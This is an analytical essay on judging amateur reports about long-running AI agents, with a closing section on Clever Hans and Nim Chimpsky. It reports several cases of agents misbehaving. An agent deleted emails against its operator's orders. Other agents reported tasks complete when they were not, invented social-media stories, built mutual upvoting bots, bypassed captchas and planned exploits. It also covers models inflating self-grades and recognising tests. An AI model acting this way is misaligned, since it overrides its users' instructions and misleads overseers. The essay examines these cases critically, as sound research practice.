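# How to Weigh Long-Running Reports from Amateur Builders of AI Agents

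## What these reports are and what they can claim

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, over many steps. Since early 2026, many people outside research laboratories have run an agent for weeks or months and then published an account of what it did, usually as a blog post and sometimes with a public folder of notes. Most of these accounts describe one agent run by one operator, the person who set it up, watched it and usually wrote the report. They seldom include a comparison case, and the full log usually stays on the operator's own machine. A typical report mixes claims that one good log entry could settle with claims that would need a controlled experiment, so how much a researcher should believe depends a lot on the claim.

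"Amateur" here means an outsider who works without a research protocol, neither deciding in advance what to record nor having anyone else check their interpretation of the records. The term describes method, and an amateur may be an excellent engineer. Junee (2026), in *What the agents actually did*, described four months of running three companies through his own agent software.

### Four specimens from 2026

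Ethan Kreloff's Fermi is a set of eight agents. The main one wakes on a schedule, reads its notes, picks a task, does it, grades itself out of five and stops. Kreloff's *90 Autonomous Runs* covers ninety of these cycles, but the agent itself wrote the article, during the ninetieth. The narrator writes "I" both when describing the addition of a critic agent and when mentioning a human operator who disappeared for two months, so a reader can't tell who made some of the changes to the system. Five cycles left no journal entry, and nobody looked into why. The agent never graded itself below 3, which fits what an engineer at Anthropic saw while building software for long coding jobs, where agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A report written by an agent is also a form of self-grading and deserves less trust for that reason, even when it is as frank as this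 one about earning $0.

Aurora is an agent on a Linux machine that has woken every few minutes since 16 February 2026. It too wrote its own report, *100 Sessions Running an Autonomous AI*, in which it claimed to have no human in the loop. But the turning point in the report was advice from Aurora's creator that depth beats breadth, after which the agent went from seven half-finished projects to concentrating on one. That advice was an intervention, meaning anything an operator does during a run that can change the agent's behaviour, and the report gives no count of the others.

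Loni and Clinton Stark started Molty on 21 February. It runs on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model of the user's choice to chat apps, memory files and a scheduler. Loni wrote the report, *64 Days with an Autonomous Agent* (Stark, 2026), and much of it concerns one evening when she made Molty responsible for getting Clinton to collect her from the airport. Molty called itself just the air traffic controller. She objected that it was supposed to be responsible for the outcome, and it replied that she was right and it had deflected. Later she asked whose fault it would be if nobody came, and Molty answered with a paragraph on how little it stood to lose. She later calls that admission "unprompted" in the article, although one of her own captions describes her asking directly about the stakes.

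In *I Ran an AI Agent 24/7 for 55 Days*, another OpenClaw operator, feralghost (2026), described telling an agent on a rented server to build an audience online. The operator reported 104 videos, 4 subscribers and no human edits.

For the purposes of evidence, each of these reports describes a single run, meaning one continuous operation from a fresh start. Fermi's ninety "runs" and Aurora's hundred "sessions" are not independent samples, because each cycle began from notes that earlier cycles had left. A mistake or a habit in cycle 10 could carry through to cycle 90.

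### Why researchers want them anyway

Laboratory tests of agents are short. PostTrainBench, a demanding one in which an agent has to train a small language model, stops after ten hours. Such tests also make things easier for the agent. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most of them the goal never changes, no user interrupts, and the agent can reread its progress from its own files. In real use, an owner may change his mind in week six. Academic field studies tend to be brief too. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave twenty researchers two weeks to probe agents that had live email accounts and command-line access, and documented eleven case studies. They aimed to show that serious failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they occur.

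Models can also recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could make this distinction. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because it so often remarked that it was in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

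So evidence from ordinary use is worth having, but field reports don't escape the problem entirely. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were largely school assignments and users informally trying out the model, and the airport errand fits the second description.

### How a persistent agent works

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and retains nothing afterwards. It looks like a continuous character only because of the software around it, called the harness or scaffold. The harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far into one text, which it sends to the model. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*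 defines agents as models using tools in a loop.

The text grows with every turn of the loop, but the model can only take in a limited amount at once, called its context window. When the window is nearly full, usually at 90 to 95 percent, most harnesses use compaction. They ask the model to summarise the work so far, discard the older text and carry on from the summary. This can lose important information. On a programming test whose instructions included three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found about one rule missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In logs of real users' sessions, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone disappeared around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

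Memory files are the usual remedy. In OpenClaw they are plain text, and according to OpenClaw's *Memory*, the model remembers only what is saved to disk. Some files hold the agent's persona and standing instructions, which the harness inserts into every call. Others hold daily notes that the agent can search, and just before compaction the harness prompts the agent to save anything important there. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions, so by day 60 it may be following different instructions than on day 1 even if the operator changed nothing.

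By default, OpenClaw sends the agent a "heartbeat" every thirty minutes, which is a prompt to go through a checklist and act if anything needs attention. It can also start jobs at set times. An agent that seems to act on its own at three in the morning is most likely responding to a heartbeat or a scheduled job.

The operator makes choices at every one of these points, including the model, the persona, the permissions, how often to wake the agent, and where to put a rule. Placement matters because of compaction. VelvetShark, a maintainer of OpenClaw, warned users that rules in the standing files survive it while rules typed into the chat do not. Wording matters too, as the engineer at Anthropic found when the phrase "museum quality" in the grading criteria pushed an agent's web designs toward one particular look. Operators also fix problems along the way. Shapira and colleagues spent several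 days refining an instruction to check email and respond when appropriate, because the agent kept answering the same messages, and their scheduled jobs often failed until an OpenClaw update on 10 February. If a report leaves out such repairs, the agent will seem more persistent than it was, because some of that persistence came from the operator.

### One deleted file, four claims

Suppose an operator tells an agent to keep a file named budget.csv, and nineteen days later the file is gone. The write-up could describe this in four quite different sentences.

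| Kind of claim | The invented event, restated |
|---|---|
| Occurrence | On day 19 the agent deleted budget.csv, which the operator had told it to keep. |
| Frequency | Agents on this setup delete a protected file about once a month. |
| Cause | The agent deleted the file because compaction had removed the instruction to keep it. |
| Motive | The agent deleted the file to hide an error it had made there. |

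To establish that something happened, such as an agent deleting a file, a report needs a record of the instruction, the command that removed the file, and the time of each. It also needs some reason to think that the agent issued the command, rather than the operator or a backup script. The agent's word is not enough, since Shapira and colleagues saw agents report a task as complete when the state of the machine showed that it was not. But with a good record, a single deletion is enough to prove that one can happen. Amateur reports are strongest when they make this kind of claim.

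To estimate how often an agent deletes protected files, the observer also needs to know how many chances it had to delete one, and over how many separate runs. The rule for what counts has to stay fixed as well. Tunguz, who runs an agent for his own work, saw its error rate stay at zero for six weeks and then climb to 34 percent, and he attributed the rise to the system no longer hiding its failures. Collecting more blog posts doesn't show how many chances agents had, since people whose agents deleted nothing have less to write about.

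A real incident shows how much harder it is to establish cause. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until she said so. It started deleting them anyway and continued despite her orders to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, an entry in a public register of AI failures, describes the agent as "reportedly" doing this. Her explanation, which Willison quoted on his weblog, was that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. That is plausible, but leftover instructions to be proactive could also have played a part. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also carried her reply to someone who suspected this, in which she said she had deleted all the such instructions she could find but might have missed some.

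Separating two possible causes requires holding one constant while changing the other. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test in 100 sessions based on Yue's story, using a simulated inbox and much the same instruction. No session had an unapproved deletion before compaction, and 30 had one after. That comparison doesn't isolate compaction, because the agent also received a message afterwards prompting it to continue. Repeating the second half with the same summaries and mailbox, but restating the rule, cut the 30 to 13. The missing rule therefore explains some of the deletions, but not all. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the rule and 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it, so most agents that lost the rule still deleted nothing. These results make Yue's explanation more likely, but they don't settle what happened in her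 inbox.

Claims about motive need the most evidence. Before writing that the agent meant to hide an error, an observer has to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a lost instruction or a general tidying-up. The behaviour then has to follow the supposed aim, with the agent deleting the file only when it contains the error, or finding another way to hide the error when the operator blocks deletion. Asking the agent why it acted does not establish the motive, because the answer is new text that the model produces in response to the question and everything else in its context window. Molty confessed to deflecting right after Stark had told it what it was supposed to be doing.

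### Terms for checking a claim

A confound is another factor that varied along with the supposed cause and could explain the result. In March feralghost moved the agent from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet to save money, so any later change in its behaviour could come from the model as easily as from accumulated experience. Professional studies have confounds too. When Li and colleagues measured how test-like real-world transcripts looked, 11.25 percent of the variation in scores came from which model had generated the transcript, which should have made no difference.

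An expectancy effect is a result that the observer's expectations produce, either by cueing the subject or by influencing how the observer interprets and records events. The airport errand may well contain both kinds. Blinding guards against them by hiding each case's condition from whoever handles or scores it. Amateurs can do this. The Starks also ran a four-week single-blind comparison of four models behind Molty and found no statistically significant difference.

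Preregistration is a dated public record of what the researcher will count and how, made before anyone sees the data. It is useful when a prediction fails. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their method would forecast a new model's misbehaviour better than assuming the previous model's rates would hold, and then had to report that the data did not support it.

Log provenance is the evidence of where a log came from, whether it is complete and whether anyone has altered it. OpenClaw's *Compaction* states that the full conversation stays on disk even after compaction, so many operators could publish the raw record. Kreloff released the code and all 85 journal entries, but a journal entry is the agent's own account of a cycle, which is weaker evidence than the commands the agent issued.

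Replication is a new test of the same claim on new data, preferably by someone else. Wang and colleagues' test of Yue's explanation came close to being a replication. A claim about what an agent became after two months is much harder to replicate, because a second person would need the same model, the same files and a similar two months with the agent.

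## Three Claude agents left running for two weeks

In February 2026 an operator posted a claim like that about how three agents had changed over roughly two weeks on LessWrong, a discussion forum. All three were copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.6 on an otherwise empty server. They had full permissions, so they could install software, browse the web and schedule their own jobs. They shared an account on Manifold, a prediction market with play money, and each had an account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A messaging system let them write to each other and wake each other up. It also sent all three the time and a reminder to keep going.

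The operator listed what he had told the agents, which many such reports leave out. He asked the first agent to join Moltbook, maximise engagement and persuade the other users that it was their democratically elected government. That agent wrote the starting instructions for the second, and those two wrote the instructions for the third. He had them bet on Manifold, build the messaging system, ping each other often, follow his news feed and put together a training dataset. In between, he says he told them "approximately a million times" to keep going or do whatever they wanted. He also chatted with them about how they felt about the experiment, and thought this had probably affected their behaviour.

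He mainly observed that the agents got "more unhinged the longer they run for". He also reported that they invented stories for their Moltbook posts, dropped old goals as soon as he gave them new ones, and forgot his rules, then forgot to check the file where he had made them write the rules down. They also made basic mistakes, such as when one tried to release a spam filter to the public by posting the location of a file that was on its own private server. But strangers who tried to trick them into breaking their instructions mostly failed.

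Most of these are claims that something happened, and there's little reason to doubt them. He pasted some of the terminal output, including one long refusal. The claim about running time is harder to accept because it is a claim about cause and effect.

### What else changed with running time

He gave three incidents in support. When he proposed the fake government to a fresh copy of Opus 4.6, it objected that the plan was dishonest, while a long-running agent called it "brilliant" and went along. Two of the agents built a program that automatically upvoted each other's posts, and when the third came online, it liked everything they were doing but asked to stay out of the upvoting. An agent trying to make 1,000 in Manifold's play money wrote a plan that included looking for exploitable flaws in the site's code, then refused to carry out the plan after compaction.

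The Manifold incident doesn't fit the claim very well. The agent wrote the plan first and refused later, the reverse of what we would expect if running time were the cause. The dates don't fit well either. In the plan, the agent refers to 13 February as tomorrow, and the operator also pasted a log from 24 February. If the two weeks ended around 24 February, the agent was already proposing exploits in the first few days.

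The upvoting incident has a different problem, which is that the two older agents had built the program and the newcomer hadn't. Quite a lot of other things also changed as the agents ran:

- The context got longer. The operator didn't report how long, and it could have been very long, since thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, lists a trial version of the model with a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).
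- Compaction rewrote it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary restates the agent's situation in another voice, which can change how cautious the agent should be. The Manifold plan came back to the agent as a finished document to implement, with all of its dubious parts together, and may have looked worse that way than it did while the agent was adding one idea at a time.
- The agents' own plans and actions piled up. The operator called the earlier context "entirely innocuous", but by his own account these agents had at some point built the upvoting program, automated the solving of captchas (tests meant to keep bots out) and posted invented stories.
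- So did messages from the other agents, which were often very enthusiastic about the whole project.
- The operator kept prompting them, including with questions about their feelings.
- The wording of requests varied. He noticed that if he asked one agent whether it was comfortable with an idea, it might say "maybe", whereas if he told another that he had an amazing idea, it would often call the same idea genius.

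The last of these could explain the fake-government incident by itself. He didn't say whether he worded the request the same way for the fresh agent and the long-running one, or how many times he tried each.

### Three agents, one run

The three agents were not independent, although the post can give that impression. The first agent helped write the instructions for the other two, and all three shared a betting account and messaged each other throughout, so a habit that one picked up by chance could spread to the others. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pairs of models in conversation followed a similar path through the space of topics. So if one agent proposes a plan and two others praise it, that should count as one observation, and adding a hundred agents to the same messaging system would not change this. To get three observations, the operator would have needed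 three servers with no contact between them, each starting from the same human-written instructions.

The new agent's objection to the upvoting counts for slightly more than the agreement does, because the two upvoters had written its instructions.

### A ten-millionth of the text

The operator anticipated the complaint that he had steered the agents. He argued that they were effectively autonomous because they soon forgot what he said, sometimes ignored his suggestions, and ran continuously, so his messages made up about one ten-millionth of what they read.

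A figure that small probably counts every rereading of the context, and the agents reread an instruction that is still in the context as often as everything else there. The bigger problem is that a share of the text doesn't measure influence. The agents read most of their Moltbook and Manifold material because he had sent them to those sites.

Experiments have shown that a few words of instruction can greatly change what an agent does. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated share portfolio with one goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news stories pushed them toward another, such as cutting emissions. When the goal was profit, drift away from it reached 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Adding two sentences to the standing instructions, saying that profit was the only goal and emissions didn't matter, nearly eliminated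 the drift. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, saw something similar in a single run of about ten weeks, in which an agent designed image-recognition models. At one point they gave it a list of five example directions, and it then tried versions of all five. They published a table of every human intervention, which included this list as one that had shaped the direction of the research, and they called their findings scoped observations from one run. The LessWrong operator's list of instructions is a rougher version of that table, without dates or exact wording.

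His own observations also count against him. When he told the agents to do whatever they wanted, they reliably did the things he mentioned as possibilities. If he mentioned none, they usually carried on with the last concrete thing he had asked for. Rapid forgetting weakens the influence of early instructions but strengthens that of the most recent one. The automatic pings also suggested what to do. Two in the log, at 14:00 and 14:30, both suggested checking messages, Moltbook, the server and Manifold. The agent checked its messages, the server and a Manifold market after the first ping, and tried Moltbook after the second. At one ping every half hour, each agent would have received 48 such suggestions a day.

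### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The operator could test his claim with the fake-government request if he has kept the agents' transcripts. He would load a saved context into the model, make the request, record the answer and discard that copy, so that the request doesn't affect anything later. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on real coding sessions. He would then repeat the test with different contexts, keeping the model and the request the same.

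| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A fresh context against a long one full of someone else's ordinary work | More agreement in the long context |
| The agent's own past | Someone else's work against the agent's own history, at equal length | More agreement with its own history |
| The other agents | Its history with their messages, and with neutral text in their place | Less agreement without the messages |
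| Compaction | The full history against its summary | Agreement changes after the summary |
| Wording | A neutral and an excited request, in every context | More agreement with the excited request |

Saved contexts from days 1, 4 and 14 would show whether agreement increases gradually, as the word "longer" implies. The operator's prompts, like the other agents' messages, could be replaced with neutral text.

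Each context needs many answers, because a model can respond differently to the same text. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) drew 24 next actions from each version of an agent's history and carried out none of them, which keeps the cost down. But 24 answers from one saved context only describe that moment in that run. To say anything about Opus 4.6 in general, he would need perhaps twenty runs, each from a fresh start. Someone else should then sort the replies into refusals, reluctant agreement and willing agreement, without knowing which context each came from and with any details that would reveal it removed.

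Nobody seems to have run exactly this, but controlled studies have covered parts of it.

### What controlled studies have found

Length alone does affect refusals, but not always in the same direction. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 percent to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the abstract, but only by about half according to the results section. By then it was also failing at harmless tasks, so it may simply have stopped functioning. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

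The evidence on newer Claude models points away from what the operator saw. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested questions that contain a false assumption and found that Claude Haiku went from never refusing to answer to refusing 89.6 percent of the time as the context grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Sonnet 5 reached 78.8 percent at 512,000 tokens. The models didn't become more sycophantic. Declining a trick question is very different from declining a dishonest plan, but if context length made an agent call the fake government brilliant, one would expect at least some increase in sycophancy in these tests.

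The agent's own history looks like a better explanation. In another test, Arike and colleagues had agents pursue a temporary goal and then return to the main one. The longer the temporary phase, the worse the agents were at returning. To find out why, the researchers replaced that phase with one token repeated to the same total length, and drift was mostly much lower. Then they kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had said and done with random strings. Drift rose as the random strings accumulated, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. Most of the correlations behind this interpretation were not statistically significant, and the models are old.

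In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test on newer models, with ten runs for each. Apart from minor fluctuations, all of them kept to their goal for 30 steps under pressure. But Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the different tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also influenced by its own earlier actions. After it had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its instructions to prioritise emissions, and without its reasoning mode it consistently failed to switch. Most of the models recovered from an inherited history in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends a lot on the task.

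If Opus 4.6 behaves similarly, an agent whose context is full of its own schemes would be more likely to accept another. This would also fit the Manifold refusal, because compaction removes the earlier replies that the agent might otherwise have continued. It's probably the best available explanation of the operator's three incidents, although differences in wording could also have contributed.

The idea that agents change steadily over time has less support. Ding and colleagues measured persona drift, a change in how much a model still sounds like the assistant its developer trained. They collected 57 long working sessions from 29 donors. At points along each session, they asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best, and compared the answers with those the same model gave after meaningless filler of equal length. A second model scored the answers from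 0 to 3 without knowing which context they came from. When they tried one session on 23 models, 17 shifted by at least 0.3 points.

Across all the sessions, the shift was already there at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. The average change over 169 compactions was only -0.03. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work produced about as much drift as the real one, so the effect seems to come from having done agent work rather than from any particular history. The size of the drift is uncertain, because the five models that judged it in a later check disagreed even about its average direction. Sounding less like an assistant also doesn't mean being more willing to deceive people. Still, someone who spoke to an agent on day 1 and again on day 14 could easily mistake an early jump for a slow decline.

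The operator's less dramatic observation, that the agents made elementary mistakes, has better support. *No Reset* (2026) tested Opus 4.6 itself on a series of coding tasks. Letting it keep up to 900,000 tokens of its history lowered its success rate by 7.1 percentage points. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the number of steps mattered more than the amount of text. Each doubling in the number of steps cut an agent's odds of success by about a third, whether or not the researchers padded the context, and by half when they compressed it.

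### The taste for consciousness

The agents' favourite topics on Moltbook were AI, simulations, consciousness, what is real, mathematics and whatever they had been working on. The operator said he hadn't told them what to write about, except for the government stunt. He didn't count the posts by topic, but the pattern is believable because it has turned up elsewhere.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, with a memory store and a way to message the operator. GPT-5 and o3 took up practical projects in all six of their runs, such as an algorithm inspired by ant colonies. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized about its own nature in all three of its runs, and in each of its three runs Claude Sonnet 4 either did the same or ran experiments on its own thinking.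 Since every model received the same prompt, the difference must come at least partly from the models.

Even so, these agents weren't entirely alone. The prompt told them that they existed in cycles and were "designed for continuous exploration", which invites some reflection. The operator also answered their messages, and one Opus run turned philosophical after he mentioned that he was mortal. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and Gemini sent him between 5 and 8 messages per run on average, and in all nine of their runs the agents began examining themselves. GPT-5 and o3 averaged fewer than 3, and this happened in none of their runs. Perhaps models that tend toward philosophy also ask more questions, or perhaps the operator's answers encouraged the reflection. With only three runs per model, it is hard to tell.

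Anthropic reported a more extreme version in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document released with the model. The company let copies of the model talk to each other, giving them only what *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes as a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact. The conversations tended to end in what the card calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, full of gratitude, silence and talk of unity. A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, reports that this happened in about 100 percent of conversations. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* found that Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite all reached the same state within the first half of a conversation and stayed there, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge that classified the conversations.

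Three copies of Claude that message each other all day are in a fairly similar situation, so talk of consciousness among them is roughly what one should expect from the start. It is weak evidence of what two weeks of running did. The operator's questions about their feelings, and an audience of other AI agents, would also encourage such talk. To show that the collective added something, the operator would need to compare its posts with those from a single fresh copy of Opus 4.6 that had the same Moltbook account and the same pings.

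The topic might also have contributed to the other changes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen 3 32B, over 100 conversations on each of several subjects. Coding moved the model only slightly away from its usual assistant character, while philosophical talk about AI self-awareness moved it much further, within 15 turns. An agent that spends its free time discussing whether it is conscious may drift because of the topic, regardless of how long it has been running.

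### What the agents' explanations are worth

When the operator pressed the agents on why they had made things up on Moltbook, they said they were exaggerating because they didn't have anything to write about yet. The explanation is plausible, but the agents had just been inventing stories, and the operator's question already assumed they had lied. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model's stated reasoning may help it reach an answer without accurately describing how it got there.

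Self-reports do sometimes match behaviour. Arike and colleagues asked each agent what its goal was at the end of its trading run, and the models that drifted most also named the wrong goal most often. Menon and colleagues, however, found agents that wrote as though they were following their instructions when their investments showed they were not. Both teams could check what the agents wrote against a record of trades.

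Reports about inner experience can't be checked against such a record. Szeider asked his agents to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). He then gave each agent's history to the other models, which answered as if it were their own. GPT-5 rated its own history 1.0 on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same history 7.3. Grok 4 gave its own history 1.0 but gave Sonnet's 9.3. The rating therefore depended on both the model and the history it read, and an answer to "how do you feel about the experiment?" probably does too.

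The operator also wrote that the agents seem to "actually believe their own rationalizations". He based this on how they would express discomfort with the upvoting program, talk themselves into it, and later post about it openly, as if they had nothing to hide. But once an agent has written that Manifold is "just a game", that sentence stays in its context and makes similar sentences more likely. To distinguish this effect from something more like a belief, he could give a fresh copy the facts about the upvoting without the excuses and see whether it reaches the same view.

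The agents' excuse that they had nothing to write about is testable too. If it's true, they should invent less on days when they have real work to report. Anyone with the server logs could check their Moltbook posts against what they had done.

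## Clever Hans, Nim Chimpsky and the observer's expectations

The operator of the three Claude agents noticed that they tended to follow his hints. Psychologists have known about this problem for more than a century, mostly from work with animals. An honest and attentive observer can unknowingly produce the behaviour he is studying, and some of psychologists' methods for detecting this are simple enough to use on an AI agent.

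### A horse that did arithmetic

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin, had a horse called Clever Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans could apparently add fractions, spell, and name the weekday of any date. Trickery seemed unlikely. *People studying people* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1997) points out that von Osten made no money from the horse and let other people question it when he was away.

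The psychologist Oskar Pfungst gave the explanation in *Clever Hans*, his account of the experiments. His main method was to set the same kind of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when he didn't. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
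|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Picking out a named word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

So Hans couldn't read, add or count, but he was clearly reacting to something. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and found that he was right in 89 percent of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 6 percent of the 35 in which he couldn't. (Popular accounts often mix up the two experiments. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for instance, gives 6 percent as the score when von Osten didn't know the answer.)

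The blinder test had given a much less clear result at first, because von Osten supplied blinders that were too small. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Pfungst counted these separately, but von Osten counted them as tests without sight. His method would raise the score without sight from 24 percent to about 53 percent and make it look as though Hans could often answer correctly without seeing anyone. An operator faces the same choice when he can't tell whether he prompted something an agent did and has to decide whether to call it spontaneous.

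The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads came up with a tiny jerk, and he stopped. If the jerk came late, Hans would start another tap and then pull back, and admirers had thought he was correcting himself. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until 20, Hans tapped 20.

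People could give the signal without knowing about it. Pfungst, who started out somewhat sceptical, gave it for some time before he discovered it. He later took the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two of them made the same kind of movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and none worked out what he was looking for.

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions he only spoke inwardly, and he ran an experiment to support this theory. When he blocked the supposed sound, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong. When he blocked it too weakly to make a difference, Hans got all 28 right, as von Osten had predicted. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans gave some correct answers with the sound blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst didn't think the question at all. Von Osten had known what each test was supposed to show, and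 presumably his head movements had followed his expectations. An operator who compares two conditions on his own agent, and knows which is which, could get equally clear support for a false theory.

### Two ways an expectation gets into the results

About sixty years later, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode set out to create this kind of error. They gave twelve psychology students five rats each and asked them to teach the rats to run a maze. As Rosenthal later described it, all the rats were of the same strain, but the researchers told six students that their rats came from stock bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs would be bad at them for genetic reasons. The supposedly bright rats learned significantly better. Rosenthal got the same result in a second study, with a different colleague and a different learning task.

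The students' beliefs could have changed how the rats behaved, for example if students handled the ones they thought promising more gently. Or the rats could have behaved alike while the students misread or misrecorded the behavior. Rosnow and Rosenthal call the first kind of bias interactional, as with Hans, and the second noninteractional, as with the French physicists who reported seeing N-rays, a form of radiation that doesn't exist.

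Rosnow and Rosenthal put the rats in the first group too, because neither study showed any sign that students had falsified their results. The students may still have made honest mistakes. One of the two men counted the recording errors in a small set of experiments and found that they favoured the researchers' hypotheses more often than chance would predict.

Better evidence of cueing comes from a different series of studies, in which student experimenters asked people to rate faces in photographs from -10 for extreme failure to +10 for extreme success. Earlier raters had found the faces neutral on average. Some students expected a mean of +5 and others -5, and the ratings they collected leaned the way they expected, although they had all read out the same instructions. John Adair and J. S. Epstein then played recordings of experimenters' voices to new participants, and the expectations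 had just as much effect. No experimenter was in the room to misread the answers, so something in the voices must have influenced the participants.

*From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement* (Holtz, 2021) describes how the psychologist T. X. Barber and several others tried to replicate the photograph study and mostly failed. Rosenthal combined their results, using methods later called meta-analysis, and replied that together they still pointed to an effect. By the end of the 1970s he had 345 studies to combine. He measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. Studies of animal learning averaged 1.73, and the median across eight fields was 0.70.

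Rosenthal was defending his own work, and some of his figures suggest that the typical effect is smaller than that. The median was 0.48 in studies with specific controls for cheating or recording errors. It was 0.38 in doctoral dissertations, which are less likely to go unreported when there is no effect, compared with 0.82 in all other studies. Expectancy effects are therefore probably real, but perhaps only half as large as the published studies imply, and part of what looked like cueing was probably bad record-keeping.

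### Nim and his teachers

By the 1970s several apes seemed to be learning language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner had taught a chimpanzee called Washoe signs from American Sign Language, and she became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, started a similar project with an infant chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, a pun on the name of the linguist Noam Chomsky.

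*Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) describes a record far more careful than most operators keep. During each session, the teacher whispered into a tape recorder what Nim signed and whether the sign was spontaneous or prompted. A sign counted as learned only if three observers had independently reported him using it spontaneously and he had done so on five successive days. By that standard, Nim learned 125 signs. Between his 18th and 35th months, his teachers logged 19,203 combinations of two or more signs.

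At first Nim's combinations seemed to follow rules. In two-sign combinations, he put "more" first 974 times and second only 124 times. To check whether he simply had a habit of putting certain signs first and others second, the team used those habits to predict how often each combination should occur. The predictions barely correlated with what he had signed, so some kind of grammar seemed possible.

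Then they transcribed three and a half hours of videotape that showed both Nim and his teachers. Eighty-seven percent of Nim's utterances came straight after something the teacher had signed, compared with about 69 percent for children at a similar stage. About 34 percent of his utterances repeated all or part of what the teacher had just signed and added nothing, compared with 18 percent of the children's. Children often added to what an adult had said, which Nim seldom did. He signed at the same time as his teacher in 71 percent of the utterances the team checked. His longest utterance was sixteen signs long, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange.

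Neither Nim's teachers nor the visiting experts who were fluent in sign language had realised how much the teachers were prompting him. Terrace later wrote in Scientific American's *Project Nim* that he had watched one of the videos at least a dozen times before he noticed that the teachers were making Nim's signs about a quarter of a second before Nim did. He had missed this because he was watching Nim's hands.

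The written record couldn't have revealed the problem, however long the team kept it, because the people noting whether a sign was prompted were the ones doing the prompting. Operators of AI agents are in a better position because the harness usually saves their messages alongside the agent's replies, but this only helps if they publish both. A report that quotes the agent's most striking lines without what came before them omits the kind of evidence Terrace had overlooked.

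### What the defenders could still claim

Terrace's team also looked at films of other apes. In the longer of two films about Washoe, each of her 35 multi-sign sequences followed a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. One sequence, "baby in my drink", about a doll in a cup, had been described as a creative use of language. The film shows the teacher pointing first to the doll and then to the cup, just after drilling Washoe on a baby in a shoe and an apple in a hat.

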